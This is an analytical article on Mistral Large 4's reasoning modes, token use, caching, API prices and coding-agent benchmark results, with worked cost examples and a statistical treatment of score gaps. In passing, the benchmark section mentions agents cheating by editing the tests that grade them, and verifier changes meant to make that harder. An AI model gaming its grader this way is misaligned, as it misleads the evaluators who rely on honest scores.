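# Mistral Large 4: reasoning modes, token use, API prices and the cost of open-weight coding agents

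## The release, and how a coding agent's bill is made up

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model from Mistral, a Paris company that has published downloadable models since 2023. It accepts text and images and produces text, and Mistral promotes it mainly for programming and defensive cybersecurity. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October 2026, in which customers could use the model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another over a network, but could not download it. On 29 October, Mistral released the weights, the numerical values inside the model, for an improved version. This version had received about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. Such training changes the values of the weights but not how many there are, so the preview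 and the released model are the same size. They can still differ in how well they do a job and how much text they process and produce while doing it, so a figure for one cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

According to Mistral's specifications, Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters (numerical values learned in training) and uses 49 billion of them for each token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that many of its layers contain a set of smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In Large 4, the router picks 4 out of 128 experts, and one further expert processes every token (Maier, *Le Chonk on the Scales*, 2026). The context window, the most text the model can handle in one request, is one million tokens.

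The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic the server does per token, and the total number determines how much memory it needs. The server multiplies and adds once for each active parameter, which comes to about 100 billion arithmetic operations per token for Large 4. A model of the same total size without experts would need some 21 times as many. Attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, adds more arithmetic as the text gets longer. All 1.05 trillion parameters have to stay loaded because the next token may go to any of the experts. Willison (2026) noted that a DeepSeek model with 304 billion parameters is a 167-gigabyte download; at the same number of bytes per parameter, Large 4 would fill nearly 580 gigabytes. Its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large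 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). From Large 3 to Large 4, the active count grew by a fifth and the total by more than half, so memory needs rose much faster than arithmetic per token.

Open weights are parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, within the terms of the licence. Most leading models are closed, as Nolan points out in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026), and customers can reach them only through the developer or its partners. With open weights, a buyer can pay Mistral by the token, look for another company that hosts the same model, or run it on its own hardware. The cost figures that accompanied the release are API bills, which are based on the number of tokens used.

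### The loop and the harness

A coding agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools for reading a repository (a project's store of code), running commands and editing files. The harness is the software that supplies the tools and prompts and keeps the loop running. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions, a note on the working directory and the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list files or run tests. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. One user instruction can lead to hundreds of these round trips, each counted as a turn in the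 arithmetic below.

Sending everything back is the expensive part. Each Codex request is self-contained, so the tenth holds the instructions, the user's message and the nine earlier rounds of tool calls and results, and the eleventh holds all of that plus one more round. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured token use by eight models working on 500 real software issues. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single code-reasoning question. Input tokens made up most of the difference.

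The harness decides what goes into the prompt, so the same model can cost different amounts to run in different harnesses. The research institute imec compared three harnesses on the same two models, measuring accuracy, token use and reuse of earlier prompts. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent benchmarks of AI models, also lists agent variants separately in its coding ranking. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives a variant its own row even if only the reasoning setting differs.

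### Three rates and one formula

Providers charge different prices for different kinds of token because the work differs. Output costs the most because the model has to generate it one token at a time, as Bai and colleagues explain. Fresh input, which is text the server has not processed before, costs less. Cached input costs the least because the server can reuse the results of processing that text for an earlier request. Reasoning tokens, which the model writes for itself before it acts or answers, are billed as output, since Mistral's price list has no separate rate for them. Large 4 has three reasoning modes, low, medium and high (the default), which control how much reasoning the model does.

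The cost of a task is then a sum of three products:

**cost per task = fresh input × its rate + cached input × its rate + output × its rate**

For the released model, Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.07 for cached input and $2.10 for output. One output token costs as much as three fresh input tokens, or thirty cached ones. Some providers, including Anthropic, also charge for writing text into the cache, which adds a fourth charge to the bill.

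The discount on cached input applies only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. Even then, according to Mistral's *Prompt caching*, a cache hit is likely but not certain. An agent's prompts fit this condition well, because each one is the previous prompt with text added at the end. In an example in xAI's *Prompt Caching*, a conversation's second request is 120 tokens long and its third is 200, of which 120 come from the cache. But a change near the start of the prompt prevents everything after it from being read from the cache. Bolin lists several such changes in Codex, including switching the model or changing the available tools mid-conversation. An early version of Codex also lost cache hits because it didn't list certain tools in a consistent order.

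### Fifty turns of an agent

Take an agent that starts with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens to the context on each turn. The first request carries 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000, the fiftieth 108,000. In general, with a starting prompt of P tokens and d more per turn, n turns read

**n × P + d × n × (n − 1) / 2**

input tokens. For 50 turns that is 500,000 + 2,450,000, or 2.95 million. Yet the agent has only ever seen 108,000 different tokens, the contents of the last request. The other 2.84 million, 96% of the input, are repeats.

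To turn this into money one has to assume an amount of output. Suppose that the model itself writes 500 tokens per turn, in reasoning and tool calls, and that the tools' results make up the rest of the 2,000. At Mistral's rates, and with every repeat coming from the cache, the run costs about 33 cents:

| Kind of token | Tokens | Share of tokens | Rate per million | Cost | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
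| Fresh input | 108,000 | 3.6% | $0.70 | $0.076 | 23% |
| Cached input | 2,842,000 | 95.5% | $0.07 | $0.199 | 61% |
| Output | 25,000 | 0.8% | $2.10 | $0.053 | 16% |
| Total | 2,975,000 | | | $0.327 | |

With no cache at all the same run would cost $2.12, more than six times as much.

Going from 25 turns to 50 raises the input from 850,000 tokens to 2.95 million, about three and a half times as many. Bolin says that an agent's traffic grows with the square of the conversation's length, but that cache hits keep the work of running the model roughly proportional to length. The customer gets only part of that benefit, because the provider still charges a tenth of the price for every repeated token. The cost of cached input therefore still grows with the square of the length, and in this example it overtakes the cost of fresh input at the 18th turn.

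Measurements of working agents are close to these proportions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of bugs that require changes in several places, cache reads made up 96% of the input to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares a company's use of Claude Opus through an API with its use of a GLM model on its own servers. The Opus agent took in 15.31 billion tokens and produced 20.2 million, or one output token for about every 760 input tokens. On the company's own servers, 86.4% of the prompt tokens came from the cache, somewhat less than in the idealised run above. In the study's cost model, caching cuts the Claude bill by 88.6%, close to the 87% saving on input in the 50-turn example.

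Cached input can also be the largest item in dollars, despite its low rate. Bai and colleagues found this at every stage of one model's work, from setup to final checks, when they broke down spending by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a single run they tracked turn by turn, the cost of rereading cached input rose slowly and predictably. Spending jumped when the agent added new material to the context by opening files or running tests, or when it wrote something long.

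### From a token count to a cost

The total number of tokens is a poor guide to the bill. If the cache fails once, on the 40th turn of the example, the server has to process 86,000 old tokens again at the full rate, which raises the bill by 5 cents, or a sixth, without changing the token count. If the model writes 1,000 of each turn's 2,000 tokens instead of 500, the total rises by less than 1% and the bill by 16%. An agent that finishes in 25 turns uses 71% fewer tokens than one that takes 50, and costs 12 cents with a working cache. Without a cache, at the same input and output rates, the 25-turn job costs 62 cents, nearly twice as much as the 50-turn job with one.

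*Agentic-imodels* (2026), a study in which agents develop interpretability tools, reports cache reads separately from all other tokens because the two are not comparable measures of computing. Artificial Analysis cautions in the notes to its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* that using fewer tokens does not always mean a lower cost, because prices differ by token category and caching can change the bill considerably. Since November 2026, the company has calculated the costs in its coding ranking from the test runs' token counts and live measurements of each model's usual cache hit rate, so that an unusually high or low hit rate in one run does not determine the cost.

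Mistral announced with the weights that Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the Coding Agent Index. This index is Artificial Analysis's average over three tests of coding agents. Artificial Analysis also publishes a broader composite, the Intelligence Index. The average API cost of a task on that index fell by 51%, from $4.21 for the preview to $2.06 for the released model in its default mode, according to figures in Artificial Analysis's *Mistral*.

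The figures come from different tests and have different baselines. The 47% compares how many tokens two companies' models used on coding work. The 51% compares the dollar cost of running two versions of one model on nine tests, which Artificial Analysis lists as including physics problems, professional documents and office software as well as code. The 51% therefore doesn't measure what a buyer saves by choosing Large 4 over GLM-5.3, and it also depends on the prices in effect at the time. The 47% can't be converted directly into dollars, because Artificial Analysis counts cached input, fresh input, reasoning and other output in its token totals. At Mistral's rates, a million tokens saved could be worth 7 cents or $2.10, depending on which kind they were.

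## The three reasoning modes and what each one costs

Mistral charges the same rates for all three of Large 4's reasoning modes, so their costs differ only with the amount of text the model writes and rereads. Mistral recommends low mode for simple tasks, medium for everyday ones and high, the default, for the hardest. The table shows this guidance alongside the Intelligence Index results that Artificial Analysis listed in early December 2026.

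| Mode | Mistral's recommended use | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Simple tasks; replaces the earlier "none" setting | no result | no result | no result |
| Medium | Everyday tasks | 23 | $1.41 | 11.3 minutes |
| High (default) | The hardest tasks, which need precision and thorough reasoning | 26 | $2.06 | 15.0 minutes |

Mistral Small 4, which Mistral (2026) released in March, already had adjustable reasoning in a single set of weights. Its setting had two values, "none" for quick replies and "high" for step-by-step reasoning.

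### Setting the mode

A developer sets the mode with the reasoning_effort parameter in the API request. According to the *Reasoning* page of Mistral's API documentation, Large 4 accepts only the values low, medium and high. The default is high, so an agent runs in the most expensive mode unless its developer changes the setting. People who run the weights themselves, for instance with Unsloth, pass the same value to the chat template, the code that turns a list of messages into the single text the model reads. Mistral recommends the same sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token, in all three modes.

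Large 4 always reasons before it answers, even on low. Mistral tells customers who move from the old "none" to low to expect more output tokens and a longer wait.

The names of the levels also differ between models. GLM-5.3, which Mistral offers through the same API, accepts low, high and max. Comparing two models set to "high" can therefore mean comparing one model's top level with another's middle level.

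Each reply from Large 4 has a thinking chunk, which holds the reasoning, and a text chunk, which holds the answer. In multi-turn conversations, Mistral wants developers to send both back with the next request. Leaving out the thinking chunks saves tokens, but Mistral warns that doing so significantly degrades the output, because the model relies on its earlier reasoning to stay coherent from one turn to the next.

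An agent that follows this advice pays for each piece of reasoning many times. In the 50-turn run from the previous section, a reasoning token written on the first turn is billed at $2.10 per million as output, $0.70 when the harness first sends it back, and $0.07 in each of the 48 requests after that. The total is $6.16 per million, nearly three times the output rate. The average for reasoning from all 50 turns is about $4.43, so a mode that shortens the reasoning saves about twice the output rate for each token it removes.

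### How one set of weights learns several levels

All three modes run on the same weights. In the published recipes for such settings, the prompt carries a label for the effort level, and training teaches the model to reason at greater or lesser length depending on the label. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, describes its recipe in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It adds a line to the beginning of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation, that gives a reasoning effort between 1 and 100. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each training problem several times at each of several effort levels. Each answer's reward includes a deduction for length:

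**deduction = k × reasoning tokens / reference length**

The deduction has a cap. The factor k falls exponentially as the requested effort rises, so the same long answer loses much more at low effort than at high effort. Training compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem at the same effort level.

An example with invented numbers shows why this makes the same weights behave differently at different effort levels. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, the reference length is 10,000 tokens, and the model solves a problem 60% of the time with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 75% of the time with 8,000. At low effort, where k is 0.5, short reasoning averages 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 points and long reasoning averages 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. At high effort, where k is 0.05, the averages are 0.59 and 0.71. Training therefore pushes the model towards short reasoning at low effort and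 long reasoning at high effort.

DeepSeek's API offers three of the effort levels: 50 (low), 75 (high) and 100 (max). Between effort 25 and effort 100, the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 66.0% to 74.2%, and its output became roughly two and a half times as long. Most of the gain came from the earlier increases in effort, while the last step to 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for a marginal improvement. DeepSeek recommends moderate levels for everyday agent work.

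The strength of the penalty is hard to get right. In an experiment in *e1* (2025), the effort setting had no effect on length or accuracy when the fixed penalty was small. With a penalty ten times as large, the setting worked within a narrow range, but the model wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens on every set of problems. *e1* instead proposes a method based on the model's own attempts during training. Although *e1* trained the model only on mathematics, the effort setting also worked in other subjects. DeepSeek similarly reports that control its model learned on single answers carried over to long agent runs.

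A uniform length penalty also discourages long reasoning on the problems that need it. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty on correct answers to problems that the model rarely solves. It multiplies the penalty by the solve rate raised to some power. If the power is 1, a correct answer to a problem that the model solves one time in ten gets a tenth of the full penalty. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes length penalties as a primary strategy for efficient reasoning and lists many variants. One of them, Light-R1, limits the reward for shortening correct answers so that their length does not collapse early in training.

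The label can also be a number of tokens. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained with an instruction to think for at most N tokens, with N drawn from five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384. The model trained for about 300 steps to match the budget, then for about 100 more to use fewer tokens than the budget where it could.

More reasoning does not guarantee better answers with any of these methods. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with different length controls, starting with a small model on mathematics. In many combinations of model and test, accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell.

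Mistral has disclosed much less about Large 4. When it opened the preview, it promised to share details of its post-training methodology, meaning the training that follows initial learning from large amounts of text. When it announced the weights, it mentioned better reasoning efficiency but did not explain how it trained the modes. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line, Mistral reports that the released model scored 13 percentage points more than the preview with 30% fewer output tokens. Mistral may well have used a length penalty, the usual way to shorten reasoning without losing accuracy, but that is a guess from general practice. The schedule is consistent with this guess, since Mistral had three weeks after the preview to add the medium mode, and the HyperCLOVA developers needed only about 400 training steps to teach a model five budgets.

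### Medium against high

On the Intelligence Index, medium costs 32% less than high and scores three points lower. It scores two points lower than the preview and costs a third as much.

Medium also takes 25% less time per task, and the wait for the first token of an answer, including any reasoning before it, falls from 46.5 seconds to 30.1. The times are less stable than the scores because Artificial Analysis calculates them by dividing the number of output tokens by the server's output speed, which varies. Another snapshot of the same page lists 14.8 minutes per task for medium, with the score still at 23.

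No comparable figure exists for low. Artificial Analysis lists 11 models and settings on Mistral's service, but not Large 4 on low. Mistral's own chart of coding score against tokens shows only medium and high, and the announcement gives a score only for high, 48% on the Coding Agent Index. DeepSeek's results are no substitute, since its "low" is effort 50 on a scale that Mistral does not use. Customers therefore have to test low on their own tasks to find out whether it is good enough.

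The 32% saving is an average over nine tests, and a coding agent may save much less. If a lower mode made the model write 25% less on each turn of the 50-turn run and changed nothing else, the bill would fall by 8%, from 32.7 cents to 29.9, because most of the bill is for tool results and rereading old text. To save a third, the agent would also have to finish in fewer turns or open fewer files, unless reasoning made up a far larger share of the bill to begin with.

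### When starting on medium saves money

A customer can also use both modes on the same task: try it on medium and, if the attempt fails, start again on high. Every task then costs $1.41, and each failed one costs another $2.06. If medium solves a share p of the tasks, the average is

**cost per task = $1.41 + (1 − p) × $2.06**

This is less than the $2.06 cost of using high from the start if p is greater than 1.41 / 2.06, or 68%. The average is $1.82 at a success rate of 80%, a saving of 12%, and $1.62 at 90%, a saving of 22%. At 50% it is $2.44, which is 18% more than using high alone. Quality need not suffer, because a task fails only if both modes fail at it.

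Starting on medium is faster on average only if medium solves more than 75% of the tasks. If it solves between 68% and 75%, the customer saves money but loses time. A task that needs both attempts takes about 26 minutes.

The score of 23 can't be used as p because the Intelligence Index is a composite, not a success rate. But if medium solved only 23% of some set of tasks, starting with it would cost $3.00 per task, nearly 50% more than high. Starting with medium makes sense for routine work, such as small fixes in a familiar repository, but not for tasks the model usually fails.

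The 68% threshold also assumes that high would cost its average of $2.06 on the tasks medium can solve. Those tasks are probably easier than average, so high would probably cost less on them, and medium's success would save less. The exact condition is that medium's average cost is below p times what high would have cost, on average, on the tasks medium solves. If that were $1.80 per task, the threshold would rise to 78%. In the 50-turn run, where the lower mode saved only 8%, the threshold would be 92%.

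Instead of starting over, the harness could switch to high mid-conversation, so the agent does not have to reopen files. This can break the cache. In DeepSeek's design, for example, the effort level comes at the start of the prompt, so changing it means the cached text after it can't be reused. At Mistral's rates, reprocessing 108,000 tokens of context costs about 7 cents more than reading them from the cache, far less than a $2.06 rerun. However, the failed attempt would stay in the context and could mislead the model.

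### Finding the failures

The calculation so far assumes that the customer can detect every failure at no cost. This is nearly true for projects with thorough tests, because the agent can run them for the price of a few more turns. Without such tests, a second model or a person has to check the result.

How much checking raises the threshold depends on whether the customer would also check work from high. A customer who would accept that work unchecked pays for checking only on the medium attempts, and needs a success rate above (1.41 + check) / 2.06. A customer who checks everything needs a success rate above (1.41 + check) / (2.06 + check).

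| Cost of one check | Threshold if only medium's work needs a check | Threshold if all work needs a check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 68% |
| $0.10 | 73% | 70% |
| $0.25 | 81% | 72% |
| $0.50 | 93% | 75% |
| $1.00 | never pays | 79% |
| $5.00 | never pays | 91% |

Medium mode costs 65 cents less per task than high mode, which equals 39 seconds of work by a developer who costs $60 an hour. Checking the output with automatic tests preserves most of that saving, but 39 seconds of human checking that high mode would not have needed eliminates it.

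Checks also make mistakes. Suppose medium solves 80% of the tasks, and a free check catches 70% of the failures but also rejects 10% of the good work. The customer then reruns 22% of the tasks and pays an average of $1.86 per task, only 4 cents more than with a perfect check. But the check misses wrong results from medium in 6% of tasks. A worse check can lower the API bill because undetected failures aren't rerun. If the check missed every failure and raised no false alarms, the average would be $1.41.

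The customer in this example saves about $20 per 100 tasks compared with using high mode throughout. If high mode would have solved the six tasks whose failures were not caught, the saving disappears once repairing each one costs more than about $3.30, or a little over three minutes of the same developer's time.

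## The coding-agent test: 47% fewer tokens than GLM-5.3

On the Coding Agent Index, the released version of Large 4 scored 48 out of 100, one point behind GLM-5.3 and two ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It used an average of 8.5 million tokens per task. Mistral announced that Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens than GLM-5.3, which would put GLM-5.3 at about 16 million (8.5 / 0.53), nearly twice as many.

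### How the index works

In version 2.1 of the index, the current one, Artificial Analysis averages the scores from these tests:

| Test | Tasks | What the agent does | Score for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes the code of a real open-source project | 0 if it fails any blocking check, otherwise 70% to 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Completes a technical job in a command line | Pass or fail, decided by automated tests |
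| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Explains how the code in a repository behaves | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion |

Each agent attempts each task three times, for 966 attempts in all. Artificial Analysis averages the three attempts at each task, then the tasks within each test, then the three tests. An attempt scores zero if it runs out of time, ends in an error or stops because the model or its provider refuses the task on safety grounds. It also scores zero if the agent cheats, for instance by editing the tests that grade it.

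Each test counts for a third of the index, whatever its size, so one terminal task can move the index by half a point and one repository question by about a quarter of a point.

The repository questions are harder to pass than their question-and-answer format might suggest, because an answer that misses a single criterion fails. There are 1,306 criteria in total, or ten to eleven per question. An agent that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 58% of the questions.

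The index rates a model together with its settings and its harness, the software around the model. Artificial Analysis's methodology does not name the harness behind Large 4's score. It describes a separate comparison of harnesses at their default settings, but that comparison covers GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna. If Large 4 and GLM-5.3 ran in different harnesses, some of the 47% difference in tokens may come from the harnesses.

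The comparison also depends on GLM-5.3's reasoning level. The model has three levels, and Mistral's chart of scores and token use doesn't show which one was used. If it was the highest, and that level lengthens GLM-5.3's runs as much as the top level lengthens those of DeepSeek's model, GLM-5.3 would use about 9 or 10 million tokens per task at the next level down, and most of the gap would disappear.

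### Why 49.8 became 48

The released model's Coding Agent Index score of 48 and the 49.8 Mistral had reported for the preview almost certainly come from different versions of the index, so the lower score is not good evidence that the model got worse.

| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | September to October 2026 | October to November 2026 | Since November 2026 |
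| Code changes | DeepSWE v1.1, 113 tasks | FrontierCode v1.1, 100 tasks | FrontierCode-AA 2.0, 132 tasks |
| Command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.1, 66 tasks |
| Repository questions | SWE-Atlas-QnA, 124 tasks | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, 124 tasks | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, 124 tasks |

The preview's score came from the benchmarks in version 1.5 of the Coding Agent Index, which Artificial Analysis describes on its German page *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*. Mistral reported 61.7% on DeepSWE, 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench, an average of 49.8%.

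Mistral published its figures on 29 October, before version 2.1 came out. Artificial Analysis dates its versions only by month, so the figures could come from 1.5 or 2.0, but the scores suggest 2.0. Large 4's average of 48 over three tests means a total of 144 points. It scored 41 on Terminal-Bench, which leaves 103 for the other two tests. The preview scored 121 on the other two tests in version 1.5. If the 48 also came from version 1.5, three more weeks of training would have lowered the model's total on those two tests by 18 points while raising its Terminal-Bench score by 13. It is much more likely that the tests changed.

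The new tests are harder for this model. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE as 113 problems in five programming languages, vetted by human experts, and an agent passes if its code works. FrontierCode also tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. At the same time, Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of the criteria for grading the repository questions and replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-6 Luna as the judge, so even the 59.4% has no exact counterpart in the newer version.

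The released model is probably better than the preview when both are scored on the same version. It would have scored 54.0 on version 1.5 if it had matched the preview's results on DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA and scored 41% on Terminal-Bench. The preview would have scored about 44 on version 2.0 if the extra training made no difference on that version's other two tests. The gain is about four points by both estimates.

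The score of 48 also can't be compared with scores from version 2.1. FrontierCode 2.0 is harder still, and Mistral cites a score of 19.7% for Large 4 on the version run by Cognition, the test's developer. Version 2.1 also introduced the check for copied solutions on FrontierCode, so October's scores may include fixes that an agent looked up.

### A gap of one point

GLM-5.3's lead is too small to mean anything. A difference of three points on a single test, or two of the 66 terminal tasks, changes the index by one point.

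A rough calculation shows how much chance alone can do. For a pass-or-fail test, the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the one that endless repetition would give, is

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

where p is the pass rate and n the number of attempts. At a pass rate of 41% and 198 attempts, Terminal-Bench has a standard error of 3.5 points. Assuming pass rates of about one half on the other two tests, the whole index has a standard error of 1.7 points for one model and 2.5 points for the difference between two.

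This calculation treats every attempt as independent. In practice an agent passes some tasks every time and fails others every time, so rerunning the same 290 tasks would change the scores less than it suggests. But even half of 2.5 points is more than the gap between the two models. A new set of tasks would add uncertainty. If all three attempts at a task always ended the same way, the test would effectively have 290 results per model instead of 870, and the standard error of the difference would exceed 4 points, before any reduction from testing both models on the same tasks.

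Mistral calls the two models "effectively tied", which is fair. By the same standard, Large 4 is also tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Large 4's lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, appears to come entirely from command-line work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests that work, Mistral's chart gives Large 4 41%, GLM-5.3 40% and DeepSeek 31%. Subtracting these scores from each model's total leaves Large 4 with about 103 points on the other two tests and both rivals with about 107, though the four-point difference is uncertain because the scores are rounded. A buyer whose agents mostly answer questions about code or change existing projects has little reason to expect the same lead over DeepSeek.

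### What the 47% counts

The token totals for version 2.0 very probably include cached input, since the methodology pages for versions 1.5 and 2.1 both describe totals that do. A token that the server reads from its cache counts as much as one it processes for the first time, so an agent that rereads a file's contents in 40 requests adds them to the total 40 times.

This is how a task can reach 8.5 million tokens when Large 4 can take in only one million at once. The agent in the 50-turn example would reach 8.5 million after about 88 turns, when its context would hold only 184,000 tokens.

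Mistral has not published a comparison of output tokens with GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis charts token use by type and by test, but Mistral's 47% refers to the total. Output is such a small part of the total that readers can infer almost nothing about it from that figure. Suppose GLM-5.3 used 16 million tokens per task, including 80,000 output tokens, and Large 4 used 8.5 million, including 160,000 output tokens. Large 4's total would be 47% lower, even though it wrote twice as many output tokens, which are billed at the highest of the three rates.

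The token counts are also in different units, because each model has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and Artificial Analysis uses the counts that each model's provider reports. If Large 4's tokenizer split the same code into 10% more tokens than GLM-5.3's, Large 4 would have processed 52% less text. If it produced 10% fewer tokens, Large 4 would have processed 41% less. A buyer comparing bills can ignore this, since each provider charges for its own tokens, but it matters to anyone using the 47% figure to judge how efficiently the model works.

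### Where the saving could come from

An agent can reduce its token use by taking fewer turns, writing less on each turn or reading shorter tool results. The 50-turn example, in which the model writes a quarter of the text added on each turn, shows how many tokens each change saves.

| Change to the 50-turn run | Total tokens | Reduction in tokens | Reduction in bill at Mistral's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
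| None | 2.98 million | | |
| 35 turns instead of 50 | 1.56 million | 48% | 41% |
| Model writes half as much per turn | 2.66 million | 11% | 17% |
| Tool results half as long | 2.06 million | 31% | 27% |
| Starting prompt half as long | 2.73 million | 8% | 6% |
| 40 turns, with a quarter less text added on each | 1.59 million | 47% | 44% |

Cutting the run from 50 turns to 35 lowers the input from 2.95 million tokens to 1.54 million, a drop of nearly half, because the last turns have the largest inputs. Taking 30% fewer turns could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Large 4 and GLM-5.3, even if the models differed in no other way. At the scale of the index, the example agent reaches 16 million tokens after about 122 turns and 8.5 million after about 88, which is 28% fewer turns.

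Shorter reasoning can't explain a 47% gap in the example, because the total would fall by only 21% even if the model produced no output. To reach 47%, tool results would have to shrink by three quarters. Their length depends partly on the model, which can read 50 lines of a file or all of it, and partly on the harness, which may truncate long results.

Small savings of several kinds add up quickly. In the last row of the table, an agent that needs a fifth fewer turns and adds a quarter less text on each uses 47% fewer tokens. Mistral has not broken its figure down this way, so any of these explanations, or a mixture, could be right.

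The difference in token use may also come from failed tasks. Large 4 and GLM-5.3 both fail about half the tasks, and the average includes those attempts. If GLM-5.3 used 16 million tokens on every task, and Large 4 used as many when it succeeded but stopped after 1.6 million when it failed, Large 4 would average 8.5 million tokens at a 48% success rate. Its whole advantage would then come from using fewer tokens on failed tasks. Customers would still save money overall, but a team that gives its agents only tasks they can solve would save nothing.

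The saving may also differ between kinds of work. In an invented example, GLM-5.3 uses 3 million tokens on a repository question, 15 million on a code change and 30 million on a terminal task, while Large 4 uses 3 million, 12 million and 10.5 million. The averages are 16 million and 8.5 million, a difference of 47%, but the saving is zero on questions, 20% on code changes and 65% on terminal tasks. The test with the longest runs has the most influence on the average.

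### How much token use varies

Token use varies widely even when the model and the task stay the same. Bai and colleagues found that one run of a task can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another, and that accuracy tended to peak at moderate token use. They also found that, on the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

Averaging over hundreds of attempts removes most of this variation. As a rough estimate, if the standard deviation of token use across tasks (a measure of its spread) were as large as the average, then with 290 tasks in three equally weighted tests, each model's average would have a standard error of about 6%. The real saving would very likely lie between 38% and 56%. Chance could easily produce the one-point difference in scores, but it is very unlikely to produce a 47% difference in tokens.

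A customer who tries both models on a handful of tasks has no such protection. If single runs can differ thirtyfold, one run per model can easily favour the less economical one. A useful trial needs dozens of tasks, several attempts at each, and the same harness for both models.

### 41% and 25% on Terminal-Bench

Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench in the Coding Agent Index but 25% in the Intelligence Index. The 16-point difference equals more than ten of the 66 tasks.

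The version of the test is probably not the main reason. Artificial Analysis lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 in version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, and its page on Mistral lists Terminal-Bench 4.1 in version 5.0.2. Both versions of Terminal-Bench use the same tasks, instructions and working environments, but 4.1 changed some of the verifiers, the programs that check an agent's work. Some now run the agent's code in a separate process with fewer permissions, which makes cheating harder and can lower a score. Terminal-Bench 4.1 also corrected others that had rejected valid solutions, which can only raise a score.

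The harness is the more likely cause. The Coding Agent Index measures complete agents, in which the harness may suit the model well. The Intelligence Index compares models, presumably in one standard harness so that differences in harness do not affect the ranking. The same model can fail a task in one harness and solve it in another that provides better tools, a more helpful prompt or more room to recover from mistakes.

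If the harness accounts for most of the 16 points, it makes a bigger difference on this test than Mistral's three extra weeks of training, which added 13. If Large 4 had scored 25% instead of 41%, its Coding Agent Index score would be about 43. A customer who runs the model in a basic harness should therefore expect results closer to the lower figure, at least for command-line work.

The 13-point gain is about 26 of 198 attempts, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Large 4's lead over GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench, by contrast, is one percentage point, or two attempts. Some of the 13-point gain may still come from a change in the setup. When Mistral opened the preview, it attributed the 28% to private tests that Artificial Analysis ran before the harness's public launch. Its chart of 29 October labels the same figure as self-reported. The Intelligence Index gives only weak support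 for the gain. It rose by one point between the preview and the released model, and if its nine tests had equal weight, a 13-point gain on one of them would add 1.4 points.

Mistral reports that the released model used 30% fewer output tokens on this test than the preview. That figure isn't comparable to the 47%, which covers all tokens, and it doesn't show how much total token use fell. In the 50-turn example, a model that writes 30% less on every turn lowers the total by 6%. A model that writes the same amount per turn but finishes in 35 turns also cuts output by 30%, but its total falls by 48%.

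## The API price cut and the 63% fall in cost per task

Mistral's API rates for the released model are about half the preview's list prices. But preview customers had very probably been paying the lower rates from the start, so the price they paid hardly changed.

| Dollars per million tokens | Preview, list price | Preview, lower price shown beside it | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
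| Cached input | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Output | 4.18 | 2.09 | 2.10 |

### What preview customers paid

Mistral's documentation page for the preview, dated 6 October, shows each list rate next to a second rate that is exactly half as high. The page has no label or end date for the lower rates. Franzen found no API prices in the launch materials.

A price tracker provides the best evidence of what customers paid. On 7 October, one day after the launch, ModelIndex.ai's *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed $0.68, $0.07 and $2.09 as the standard rates on Mistral's own service. An ordinary customer would therefore have paid the lower price that day. The tracker takes its data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, and excludes privately negotiated rates.

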